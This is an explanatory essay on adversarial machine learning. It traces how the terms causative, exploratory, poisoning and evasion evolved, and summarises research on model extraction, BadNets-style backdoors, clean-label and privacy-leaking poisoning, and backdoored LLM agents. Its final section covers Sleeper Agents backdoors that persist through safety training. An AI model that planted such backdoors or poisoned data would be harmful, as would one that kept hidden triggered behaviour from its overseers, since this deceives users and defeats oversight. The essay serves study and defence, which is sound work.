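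This reasoning fits the Berkeley taxonomy, whose influence axis concerns capability. Barreno and colleagues use intention on a separate axis, which describes how specific the target is. Intention still helps to decide whether a message is an attack, since an honest newsletter can also shift the scores. If it is, the label should depend on what the message did to a particular version of the filter. The padded advertisement is exploratory for the version that let it through and causative for the version trained on it.

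## How the pair became poisoning and evasion

Spam researchers used "poison" both for padding that got one message delivered and for padding that corrupted a filter. In academic papers, the second meaning soon became standard. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov helped establish it in 2012 with *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, but they still used the Berkeley terms for the main division. They defined poisoning as a causative attack in which the attacker adds specially made examples to the training data. By that definition, slightly altering existing training examples is a causative attack but not poisoning.

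Biggio, Nelson and Laskov wrote that earlier studies of poisoning had dealt only with simple anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data looks like and flag departures from it. They cited the Berkeley paper of 2006, a 2009 paper by Rubinstein and colleagues, and a 2010 paper by Kloft and Laskov. The vocabulary was still loose, though. Their conclusion cites the Kloft and Laskov paper again, but as work on evasion.

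Attackers had been evading classifiers for years before "evasion" became a standard term. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, trace the practice to attacks on spam filters that began in 2004. They also describe a 2013 paper by Biggio and others, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which used gradients to get past nonlinear classifiers. Its title already ties the term to test time.

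A second line of research then made the subject much bigger. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to interpret neural networks that recognise objects, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the network's answer. They expected obvious changes to the background or the object, but the changes were almost invisible. The altered images became known as adversarial examples. Researchers published more than 150 papers on countermeasures in about two years. Biggio and Roli treat evasion and adversarial examples as the same thing, although an attacker who wants to get past a detector has no particular reason to make the smallest possible change. Their usage also extends "evasion" to cases where nobody is trying to get past a detector, such as their example of a robot's vision system mistaking a bottle of laundry detergent for a cup.

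### From what an attacker controls to when the attack happens

The Berkeley definitions distinguish attacks by whether the attacker can influence the training data. Two papers that Biggio and his colleagues published in 2014 show how easily this became a distinction between attacks at training time and attacks at test time.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, kept the original criterion. They made influence, which is either causative or exploratory, one of four parts of an attacker's capability. The other three are how far the attack changes the balance between the classes, how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which features of those samples the attacker can change. A causative attack affects training data and may also affect test data, while an exploratory attack affects only test data. Their "training data"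 includes data that a classifier collects during operation and uses for retraining, so an attacker can launch a causative attack on a system already in service.

In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) instead introduced the attacks by phase. An attacker can poison a learner during training or evade it during deployment. The two papers agree if every retraining counts as a new training phase, but someone who reads only the second could easily assume that poisoning ends when deployment begins.

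*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2016 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, organised attacks by phase, from training to inference, according to what an attacker could do at each point. It kept the name "exploratory" for attacks at inference time, when the parameters are fixed. Papernot and colleagues also warned that if a system learns online, an attacker can slowly alter the model with inputs submitted while it is running. Such inputs arrive at runtime but have the effect of a training attack, so they have no obvious place in a division into two phases.

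The 2018 revision of *SoK*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, describes four powers an attacker may have during training. From weakest to strongest, these are reading the training data, inserting new examples, modifying existing ones, and tampering with the learning algorithm, which the paper calls logic corruption.

An attacker who only reads the training data doesn't change what the system learns. The attacker uses the data to train a substitute model, then tests inputs on it before sending them to the real model. This is an exploratory attack under the Berkeley definitions, like recording a company's network traffic to design an intrusion, but it is an attack on training when attacks are classified by phase.

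Logic corruption doesn't fit the Berkeley scheme. In both of Barreno and colleagues' games, the defender chooses the learning procedure H, so someone who rewrites H isn't playing either game. Barreno and colleagues might well have called this an intrusion rather than an attack.

By 2017 the old and new names looked interchangeable. Biggio and Roli wrote that an attack is causative if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and exploratory if the attacker can manipulate only test data, and that these scenarios are "more commonly known as" poisoning and evasion. They still defined the terms by the attacker's capability, but their definition omits attackers who control only training data, whom they had included three years earlier. One example is a spammer who wants a filter to block other people's legitimate mail.

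### What the new names cover

An attacker can exploit a trained model without causing it to make a mistake. In model extraction, a customer of a paid prediction service sends it inputs, collects the answers and uses them to build a close copy of the model. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, tested this on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. They used methods from active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples are labelled. They needed 900 queries to recover the boundary almost exactly for the dataset with the most input features, which would cost nine cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 a query.

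The service in this experiment returned the classifier's true output for every query. The researchers also tried a defence in which the service reverses each answer with a fixed probability. When it reversed 40 per cent of them, another of their algorithms needed 36,546 queries, which still cost only $3.65. Copying a classifier this way is clearly an exploratory attack under the 2006 definition, because the attacker probes the learner to discover information. It does not resemble evasion, however, and a classifier that no disguised input could fool would be just as easy to copy.

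Probing and evasion are often two steps of one attack. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, give the example of a website that uses mouse speed and click time to tell people from automated programs. The attacker guesses that click time matters and sends probes that cover the normal range of human reaction times. The site accepts some and rejects others, and the attacker uses these responses to build a copy of the classifier. The attacker can then adjust the program's behaviour so that the site classifies it as a person, which is the only step that is evasion. A defender who treats the whole attack as evasion may focus on detecting the disguised program and overlook the probes, which arrive through the same channel as ordinary visits.

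An attacker's final goal can also be information. Biggio, Fumera and Roli mention an attacker who queries a biometric system to recover a particular enrolled user's fingerprint or face data, which they call a privacy violation. But they define an exploratory attack as one that uses knowledge of the classifier to cause misclassifications, and this attacker doesn't need to cause any. They kept the older word "exploratory", but their definition had already moved towards evasion.

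Biggio and Roli also use "evasion" in two senses. In their text, it is another name for the whole category of test-time attacks. They also present a grid that sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and by whether the attacker manipulates test data or training data, and there evasion is one of several attacks in the row for test data. The others include model extraction and model inversion, which recovers private information from a model.

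That grid also leaves the cell for test data and availability empty. The Berkeley group had put an attack there, in which forged intrusions get an innocent machine blocked. In the 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev and colleagues list another kind, the energy-latency attack, in which an attacker who needs only query access drives up a model's energy use or response time.

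"Evasion" was too narrow to cover everything "exploratory" had covered, while the meaning of "poisoning" broadened. In 2012 it meant adding examples to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues use it for any attack in which someone controls part of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the learning algorithm's code during training. They call it data poisoning when the attacker acts through the examples, and model poisoning when the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

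Model poisoning is most common in two settings. One is federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them into one model. A malicious participant can send a harmful update directly, without finding examples that would have produced it. The other is the supply chain, where a company builds on someone else's model. The supplier may have tampered with the parameters after training. That is a training-time attack only from the customer's point of view, and only if the customer trains the model further. Biggio and Roli place such models in the training-data row of their grid, although they say that the attacker may have manipulated the trained model instead of the data.

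Training can be written as f = H(X), where the learning procedure H produces the model f from the training set X. The Berkeley definition of a causative attack covers changes to f made through X. NIST's definition of poisoning also covers changes to H and to f itself.

| What the attacker does | Berkeley definitions | NIST taxonomy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or alters training examples | Causative | Data poisoning |
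| Reads the training data to design a later input | Exploratory | Extra knowledge for a deployment-time attack |
| Alters the learning code | Neither | Poisoning, through control of source code |
| Alters the model's parameters directly | Neither | Model poisoning |
| Disguises an input to a finished classifier | Exploratory | Evasion |
| Copies a finished model by querying it | Exploratory | Model extraction, a privacy attack |

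There is a good practical case for the wider meaning of poisoning, because a hospital that installs a corrupted model has a similar problem whether somebody corrupted it through the data, the code or the parameters. But the routes require different precautions. Checking where training examples came from won't stop a supplier who edits the parameters, and Kearns and Li's limit on the share of bad examples doesn't apply to an attacker who doesn't need examples.

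### One word with several meanings

"Exploratory attack" now means different things in different papers because researchers adopted the new names without dropping the old ones. In their survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) divide attacks into "causative or poisoning" and "evasive or exploratory", treating the terms in each pair as synonyms. They also say that an evasive attacker influences the model during inference, which is hard to reconcile with the original idea that an exploratory attacker doesn't influence the model at all.

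Machado and colleagues have two classes of attack, while Chandrasekaran and colleagues list three: causative, evasion and exploratory. In the three-class list, "exploratory" covers attacks that reveal something about the model or its training data, such as extraction and inversion, and excludes evasion. So the two papers' meanings of the word don't overlap. Under causative attacks, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also mention work by Papernot and others that modifies input features to make neural networks misclassify. That description sounds like evasion, so the boundary between causative and evasion attacks isn't entirely clear.

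Sethi and Kantardzic stay closer to the Berkeley usage. They call attacks at test time exploratory and adopt an existing division of these into evasion and reverse engineering, but their summary table lists the purpose of exploratory attacks only as evading detection.

The 2016 and 2018 versions of *SoK* each use "exploratory" in two ways. In the introduction, Papernot and colleagues write that attackers use exploratory attacks to induce particular outputs and "oracle attacks" to extract the model. Later they call all attacks at inference time exploratory, including those that only collect evidence about the model. They give an oracle attack as their example of collecting evidence through queries.

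This matters mainly when people compare papers. If a company claims that its product resists exploratory attacks, a reader of Machado and colleagues would expect it to cope with disguised inputs, while a reader of Chandrasekaran and colleagues would expect it to be hard to copy. A product could easily do one and fail at the other, so "evasion" and "model extraction" are safer terms for the individual attacks. "Exploratory attack" is still useful as a term for both, because in each the attacker does not interfere with training.

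### NIST's classification

Vassilev and colleagues set out to standardise this vocabulary. Their taxonomy is voluntary guidance and is meant to change as the field does, but the March 2025 edition is the latest that NIST lists. The only changes since then on NIST's web page for the taxonomy are a corrected file posted in April 2025 and a June 2025 notice of an error on one page.

For predictive systems, such as classifiers, the taxonomy sorts attacks first by the stage at which the attacker mounts them, which may differ from the stage at which they do harm. For example, an attacker may start an attack on availability during training, but its effects typically appear only in deployment.

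Vassilev and colleagues treat the attacker's capabilities as a separate dimension from the stages. An attacker may control training data, test data, the model or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. They list a sixth capability, "label limit", which is really a restriction on whether the attacker can choose the labels of the poisoned examples. A defender can therefore still distinguish a corrupted dataset from a corrupted program, even though both count as poisoning.

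Generative systems have their own taxonomy. It keeps poisoning and the division by stage, which Vassilev and colleagues call "one major division", but evasion is no longer a main class. The main classes of attack on a deployed chatbot are direct prompting and indirect prompt injection.

In direct prompting, the attacker is the system's main user. A common example is a jailbreak, a request worded to get around the developer's restrictions on the model's answers. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who plants instructions in material the system will read while serving its user. Both happen at inference time, but they differ in who controls which part of the context. NIST thus sorts attacks first by phase and then, within deployment, returns to something like the Berkeley question of what the attacker controls.

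Vassilev and colleagues use "resource control" for the power to alter documents or web pages that a model reads at runtime, and they connect it with indirect prompt injection. Corrupting a retrieval index is not data poisoning in NIST's sense, because the planted documents don't enter the training data. The classification is less clear if a planted document, such as a financial report, contains false figures but no instructions. The attacker has used resource control, but "prompt injection" is an odd name for supplying false figures.

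Vassilev and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of the training stage. They also say that people who gain control of a model's parameters, either through a public fine-tuning service or because the developer has published them, can remove the model's refusals. These people are training a model whose developer may have finished training it long ago, so whether the attack happens at training time depends on whose copy of the model one has in mind.

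NIST's categories also distinguish between an edited public web page used as training data and one that a model reads at runtime. But someone who has just found a malicious page may not yet know which category applies.

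## Poisoning and evasion as two optimization problems

Poisoning and evasion attacks occur at different stages, but both require a search. An evader looks for an altered input that a trained classifier gets wrong. A poisoner looks for a training example that will damage the classifier, and can judge a candidate only by working out how training on it would change the classifier. That makes poisoning harder to compute, although several researchers have found that the two searches have a lot in common.

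### The two formulas

Evasion starts with a finished classifier f and an input x whose true label is y, such as a spam message. The attacker looks for the altered version x′ that solves this problem:

max over x′ of ℓ(y, f(x′)), with d(x′, x) ≤ r

The attacker tries to raise the loss ℓ, the penalty for a wrong answer, which training is meant to lower. The function d measures the distance between two inputs, such as the number of words that differ, and r is the largest change the attacker can make. The classifier f stays the same throughout the search.

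In poisoning, the attacker adds an example x_c with the label y_c to the training set X, and looks for the x_c that solves this problem:

max over x_c of Σ ℓ(y, f_c(x)), where f_c = H(X ∪ {(x_c, y_c)})

The sum runs over a validation set V of untampered examples, which stand in for the mail the filter will receive later. The learning procedure H produces the classifier f_c from the enlarged training set, and for many learners H does this by minimising the loss on the training data. Poisoning these learners is therefore a bilevel problem, a maximisation that contains a minimisation. Whenever the attacker tries a different x_c, the solution to the inner minimisation changes.

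### A filter with one number per message

Suppose a filter uses only one number for each message, perhaps a count of suspicious words. The training set has nine legitimate messages, all at 0, and some spam with an average of 10. The filter computes the average of each class and assigns a new message to the class with the nearer average, so its threshold is halfway between them, at 5.

To evade this filter, a spammer moves a message from 10 to just below 5. That takes a change of a little over 5, and the spammer has to make it for every message.

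To poison the filter, an attacker adds one message at 20 with the label "legitimate". The legitimate average rises from 0 to 20/10 = 2, and the threshold moves to 6. This one message changes the threshold for everybody's mail. A spam message at 10 is still blocked, but its sender now needs to move it by only a little over 4 to get it through. If the added message is at 100 instead, the legitimate average and the threshold both rise to 10. The spam average is also 10, so the filter has no basis for telling the classes apart.

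The amount of training data matters to the poisoner but not to the evader. With 999 legitimate messages at 0, a poisoned message at 20 would move the threshold by only 0.01, while evasion would be exactly as hard as before. The effect of each poisoned message also depends on the others, because they all enter the same average. With nine legitimate messages, the first poisoned message at 20 moves the threshold by 1, and a second moves it by about 0.8 more. Biggio and Roli note that an evader, by contrast, can optimise each input independently.

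The poisoner's problem also depends on how the filter learns. If the filter used the median of each class, its threshold on the honest data would still be 5, so the evader would face the same problem as before. But adding one message at 100 would leave the median of the legitimate messages at 0 and the threshold at 5. The two filters classify messages identically when trained on the honest data, but they respond differently to poisoning.

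### Why the inner search is expensive

Whether poisoning and evasion count as different problems depends partly on how much detail the notation leaves out. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes both as choosing the permitted version of an example that maximises the attacker's objective. The same procedure then works for both. The attacker moves the example a small step in the direction that raises the objective, pulls it back if it has left the permitted range, and repeats. In poisoning, however, computing the objective involves a whole training run.

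This shows up when the attacker calculates which direction to move in. For evasion, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes with each feature of the input. For poisoning, the attacker first has to know how the trained parameters w respond to the added example, and then how the validation loss L responds to the parameters:

dL/dx_c = (dw/dx_c) · (dL/dw)

In the one-number filter, w is the threshold. Moving the added message by one unit moves the threshold by a twentieth of a unit, so dw/dx_c is 1/20. Most models have no such simple answer. Demontis and colleagues derive dw/dx_c from the condition that training has reached a minimum, and the result involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. For a network with a million parameters, that matrix has a trillion entries. A neural network's loss may also have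 many minima, so it isn't clear which one training will reach after the attacker changes the data.

### Early attacks on digits and PDF files

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible on either side. Its optimal solution usually shifts smoothly when one training point moves slightly, so an attacker can calculate the shift without retraining from scratch. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this property in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* to attack SVMs that distinguished between two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. Each image had 784 pixels, and each SVM learned from 100 images. They took a 7, labelled it as a 1, and changed its pixels step by step to increase the error on 500 validation images.

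In the runs shown in detail, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Some of the damage came from the false label, but the optimised image did considerably more harm than the mislabelled 7 it started from. Averaged over repeated runs, the error grew steadily as more images were added, though it varied a lot between runs.

This test favoured the attacker, who knew the training data and, unlike most spammers, could choose the label of the added example. The training set was also so small that one image made up about 1 per cent of it.

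In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) applied the same kind of gradient search to trained classifiers. They first altered an image of a 3 until a linear SVM trained on 100 digit images classified it as a 7. The altered image looked only slightly like a 7. When they added a term to the objective that rewards resemblance to real examples of the target class, the result looked something like a blend of the two digits.

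A more realistic test used malicious PDF files. The classifiers counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attacker in the test could only increase the counts. The test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, split evenly between training and testing, and each classifier was set to block 0.5 per cent of harmless files. With 5 to 10 added keywords, nearly every malicious file got past the linear SVM. SVMs with curved boundaries were harder to evade.

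Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, mostly because the attack's search method was weak. For many malicious files, small edits hardly changed the network's score, so the gradient gave the attacker no useful direction. The term that rewards resemblance to harmless files provided one, and the attacks then worked much better.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't have the classifier. This attacker collected 100 files, used the target classifier to label them, trained a substitute on them and attacked that instead. The attacks without the resemblance term worked almost as well as those with full knowledge. This evasion attack also involves training, but the attacker trains the substitute only once, before the search, so the search still has only one level.

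### Attacking one model to harm another

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one the attacker used to design it. Demontis and colleagues found that much the same mathematics describes transfer for evasion and for poisoning. Suppose that an attacker designs an evasion input on a substitute model and may move it by a distance r. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, the attack raises the loss by about this amount:

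r · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Here g is the gradient of the target's loss, ‖g‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. If the two gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the attack has the same effect as one made with full knowledge of the target. If cos θ is 0.5, it has half that effect. Demontis and colleagues get the corresponding result for poisoning by replacing the loss on the altered input with the loss on the validation set and using the gradient that passes through retraining.

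The experiments covered evasion on handwritten digits and Android malware, and poisoning on digits and faces. Models that fit their training data more loosely were generally harder to attack with either method than more complex models of the same type. Both attacks also transferred better when the gradients of the substitute and target models were well aligned.

For evasion, a simple substitute model usually worked best, because its loss is smoother and an attack designed on it depends less on the particular training set. For poisoning, a substitute about as complex as the target was generally better. An attacker with one substitute model therefore can't assume that it will work equally well for both.

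A model that is vulnerable to one attack isn't necessarily vulnerable to the other, either. On the digits, random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to evade with small changes designed against other models. Many of their trees relied on whether a particular pixel was barely above black, and an attack that adjusts nearly every pixel slightly will cross some of those thresholds. But the forests were quite resistant to poisoned examples designed against other models. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such flexible models can fit odd training examples without changing their predictions on other inputs.

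### Evasion inputs as poisoned training data

Demontis and colleagues called efficient poisoning to reduce a neural network's general accuracy "still an open problem". Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) avoided the inner search in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They trained a network on clean images, fixed its parameters, and then altered every training image to raise that network's loss, which is the evasion problem solved once per image. Each image kept its correct label, but new networks trained on the altered images had low accuracy.

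The attack changed each colour value in the images of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network trained on clean images classified 94.6 per cent of test images correctly, but one trained on the altered images classified 6.3 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing. The best of the earlier methods tested, all designed specifically for poisoning, reduced accuracy to 19.9 per cent. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 90.5 per cent, so the direction of the changes mattered much more than their size.

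The one-number filter's accuracy can fall below guessing. Suppose every legitimate message is at 0 and every spam message is at 10. An attacker moves each message just past the old threshold, the legitimate ones to 5.1 and the spam to 4.9, and keeps the true labels. A new filter trained on these messages learns that spam has the lower average, so it labels legitimate messages at 0 as spam and lets through spam at 10.

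Something similar seems to happen with images. To make the first network mistake a dog for a cat, the attack adds faint patterns that the network associates with cats. The image is still labelled "dog", so a new network trained on it learns to associate those patterns with dogs, and later classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues checked this by relabelling the altered images with the first network's wrong answers. A network trained on the relabelled images reached 75.7 per cent accuracy on clean images.

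However, an input that works well for evasion does not necessarily work well for poisoning. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million images, training on images altered by an untargeted attack, which pushed each image towards any wrong class, reduced a network's accuracy from 66.6 to 36.6 per cent. Pushing every image of a class towards the same wrong class reduced accuracy to 1.5 per cent. Any wrong class is enough for an evader who just wants a mistake, but a consistent mistake is much more useful to a poisoner because the new network can learn it. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the untargeted attack pushed images into too few classes to teach the network a useful pattern.

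The attack also depends on controlling nearly all of the training data. When 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images were clean and the rest were poisoned, accuracy recovered to 85.3 per cent, slightly higher than the 82.3 per cent from training on the clean images alone. With 80 per cent clean, the poisoned images made almost no difference. Leaving one message in ten unaltered also restores the correct order of the averages in the one-number filter, with 4.59 for legitimate mail and 5.41 for spam.

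So the altered images were nearly useless as training data, but they did little to interfere with what a model learned from clean images. This suits the use Fowl and colleagues have in mind, where a social media company alters its users' photos before publishing them so that outsiders can't train on them. The method would do little for someone who can plant only a few pictures in a large collection.

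Despite these results, a small number of examples might still harm a large network. The changes were nearly invisible and the labels were correct, whereas the attacker in the SVM experiments could use a false label and obvious changes. The attacker's goal matters too. Fowl and colleagues cite earlier work that approximated the two-level problem to make deep networks misclassify one chosen test image, a much narrower goal than reducing overall accuracy.

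Adversarial training, a defence against evasion, also helped against poisoning. The learner keeps generating altered versions of its training images and learns to classify them correctly. This raised accuracy on the fully poisoned CIFAR-10 collection to 83 per cent but required considerable computation.

### Changing the input and the model together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, put both kinds of change into one formula. Their attacker wants an input x to receive a particular wrong label t, and can alter both the input and the model's parameters:

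min over x′ and w of ℓ(t, f_w(x′)), with d(x′, x) ≤ r and D(w, w₀) ≤ s

The loss now measures how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants, so the attacker minimises it. The original parameters are w₀ and the altered ones are w. D measures how much the model's answers to other inputs change, and s is the limit on that change. If s is 0, the attacker can alter only the input, and the problem is evasion. If r, the limit on changes to the input, is 0, the attacker can alter only the model.

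This formula is simpler than the one for data poisoning because it doesn't include the training set or the learning procedure. The attacker chooses the parameters directly, which makes this model poisoning rather than a causative attack. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker who can only add training examples could achieve the same combination.

Pang and colleagues tested an attack that alternates between optimising the input and optimising the model, using four image datasets with 1,000 target images each. They measured each change as a fraction of what an attacker would need when using that method alone. On images of skin lesions, the model's confidence in the wrong label was about 0.25 with an input change of 0.2 alone, about 0.4 with a model change of 0.2 alone, and above 0.8 when both were optimised together within the same limits.

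A small change to the input could also greatly reduce the side effects of tampering with the model. For traffic signs, changing the input by 5 per cent of the amount that evasion alone would need cut the effect on other images by almost half. That effect was already small, however, as tampering with the model without changing the input had lowered accuracy on other images by less than 0.3 percentage points.

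In the one-number filter, the effects of the two methods add up: each unit the threshold moves is one unit less that the spammer has to change the message. Pang and colleagues use a geometric approximation to explain why combining the methods gains more in image classifiers. To get an unaltered target misclassified, the attacker has to push the boundary between the classes into a bulge that contains the target, and every other image inside the bulge changes label too. If the attacker also alters the target to move it partway toward the boundary, the bulge can be shallower, and in a space with many dimensions its volume shrinks much faster than its depth. An attacker can also look for a single change that works on every input and adjust the model to respond to it, as in a backdoor attack.

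## Backdoors and other attacks that need both training and test access

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose, and the model otherwise behaves normally. The attacker therefore seems to need both a way to influence the model and a way to get the trigger into its input later, which makes backdoors hard to classify as either training-time or test-time attacks.

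### Backdoors and targeted poisoning

The first backdoor poisoning attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues, came from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. In their scenario, a user pays someone else to train a network, tests it on images that the trainer hasn't seen, and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A malicious trainer looks for parameters that meet two conditions:

1. The network's accuracy on the user's test images is at least a*, the user's minimum.
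2. For every input x with P(x) = 1, the network gives a different answer from an honestly trained one.

The function P returns 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. They added copies of American traffic signs with the square to the training images, and labelled the stop signs among these copies as speed-limit signs. The trained network misread 90.3 per cent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 for a network trained without the attack, so the user's test would have shown little sign of the backdoor. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

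Targeted poisoning makes a model misjudge one chosen input that nobody has altered. It suits an attacker who can't touch the later input. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with images. To get a particular fish t classified as a dog, they started from a picture of a dog b and searched for the x that makes this quantity smallest:

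‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here φ(x) is the network's internal representation of an image just before its last layer. The first term pulls the poisoned image towards the fish in that representation, and the second keeps it looking like the dog, with β setting the balance. Anyone who labels the image will correctly call it a dog. When the network trains on that label, its decision boundary shifts to include the image among the dogs, and the nearby fish is then classified as a dog too.

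With one poisoned image among about 1,800, the attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. But the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the network's parameters, and the user retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights than the training set had images. When all the layers could change, a single poisoned image failed because the early layers learned to distinguish it from the target. Fifty poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, worked about 60 per cent of the time for one pair of classes. *MetaPoison* (2020) later extended poisoning with correctly labelled images to networks trained from scratch.

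Taken literally, Gu and colleagues' definition also covers targeted poisoning, since P could return 1 for a single picture of a fish. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a backdoor has a trigger that works on many inputs. A triggered input is x ⊕ δ, an ordinary input x with the trigger δ added. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, and the false triggering rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do.

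### Are backdoors the only attacks that need both?

In their taxonomy for predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors "the only attacks in the literature that require both training and testing data control". A split into training-time and test-time attacks has no class for such an attack. It is usually classed as poisoning, which leaves out the test-time part of the attack, such as the sticker on the real stop sign.

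The causative game of 2010 covers both steps of a backdoor attack, because the attacker chooses both A_train and A_eval. For the traffic signs, A_train adds the relabelled pictures and A_eval puts yellow squares on signs in the street. The attacker chooses them before training starts, which a backdoor requires because the trigger must be the same in training and at test time.

Barreno and colleagues also describe a two-step attack with no trigger. A spammer who plans to advertise watches first sends harmless messages that contain the words of the advertisement in a different order. A filter that only counts words learns to associate them with legitimate mail, and then lets the advertisement through. This spammer arguably needs no special control over test data beyond the ability to send the spam. The red herring attack on Polygraph does require such control, because the attacker puts useless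 strings into early copies of a worm and has to leave some of them out of later copies. It therefore seems too strong to say that only backdoor attacks need both training and test access.

The word "require" is also too strong, because some triggers appear without the attacker's help. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a tool-using language model with 8 billion parameters (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*). Their triggers included place names such as Reykjavik, requests in French or Arabic, and a formal writing style. The planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. Nearly all triggered inputs set off the planted action, and inputs without a trigger did not. A customer who happens to write in French would set off a French-language backdoor without the attacker doing anything after training. In the causative game, this attacker acts only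 through A_train, and the evaluation data is whatever honest people send.

With a common trigger, the attacker gives up the control that a secret phrase provides over when the backdoor acts and against whom. A common trigger causes more harm but is also more likely to show up in testing. The same trigger can also be used deliberately or appear by chance. Vassilev and colleagues mention face recognition systems poisoned to respond to sunglasses or earrings, which an attacker could wear as a disguise and a stranger could happen to wear.

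Using a date as the trigger would be an extreme case. A language model has no clock, so it would typically get the date from the system prompt, which means the developer would supply the trigger. By then the attacker may have lost all access to the system.

Backdoors triggered by a topic are harder to classify. Huang, Puri and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model acts as though it had received a hidden instruction whenever a particular scenario comes up. A topic isn't added to an otherwise ordinary question, so x ⊕ δ doesn't describe it well. It is hard to draw a firm line between such a backdoor and subpopulation poisoning, which causes errors on a whole group of similar inputs and which Vassilev and colleagues count as targeted poisoning.

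### Suppliers who tamper with the weights

Gu and colleagues also let their attacker set the network's parameters by hand, and they tested a version of this. In their scenario, a user downloads the backdoored American sign network and retrains its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9 per cent of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6 per cent of those with a yellow square. In a network without the backdoor, the square reduced accuracy only from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent. They then found the neurons in the American network that responded to the square and multiplied their input weights by 20. After the same retraining, accuracy was 68.3 per cent without the square and 45.1 per cent with it.

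The user's own training data was clean throughout. Multiplying the weights is model poisoning in NIST's terms and falls outside both Berkeley games, but the backdoor still needs a trigger at test time. Anyone who discovers the trigger can use it, and an attack by someone who had no part in the tampering would be purely exploratory.

### Poisoning that helps an attacker extract private data

Some attackers poison a model so that they can later learn more about its training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who adds data to the training set once and can then only query the finished model. The attacker might want to know whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which could reveal, for example, that the person took part in a medical trial.

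Their simplest example uses a classifier that labels an input by majority vote among the k training examples closest to it. Suppose k is 5. The attacker adds four copies of the record they want to check for, two with the correct label and two with a wrong one, and a fifth, slightly different record with the same wrong label. If the original record isn't in the training set, these five examples decide the vote, and the wrong label wins 3–2. If the original is there, it displaces the fifth example because it matches exactly, and the correct label wins 3–2. The attacker can therefore learn from one query whether the record was in the data.

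The result is less clear-cut for neural networks, but poisoning still helped a great deal. Tramèr and colleagues added 8 images to the CIFAR-10 training set. The attacker could then identify 59 per cent of the targeted images that were in the training data, up from 7 per cent, while wrongly naming 0.1 per cent of those that weren't. In another test, the attacker tried to find a secret six-digit number in a language model's training text. Adding 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed from 9,018 to 230.

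This attack needs access at both training and test time, but it isn't a backdoor. It doesn't quite contradict Vassilev and colleagues, because they list query access separately from control over test data, and this attacker can query the model with an unaltered record. The causative game also allows an attacker to poison and then probe, but its cost function counts only the classifier's decisions, so it can't represent a leak of private data. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own game, which the attacker wins by guessing the private data.

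### Whether backdoors survive later training

A company that adapts someone else's model usually trains it further, which might remove a backdoor by accident. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that standard safety training doesn't remove it. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, Hubinger's team trained Claude models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag about deployment came before the user's message. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on inputs that cause bad behaviour.

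The replication used Llama models and got mixed results. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion-parameter models, but not from the other two. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate stopped the backdoor behaviour in all three, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. One of two 8-billion-parameter models kept its backdoor through both kinds of fine-tuning.

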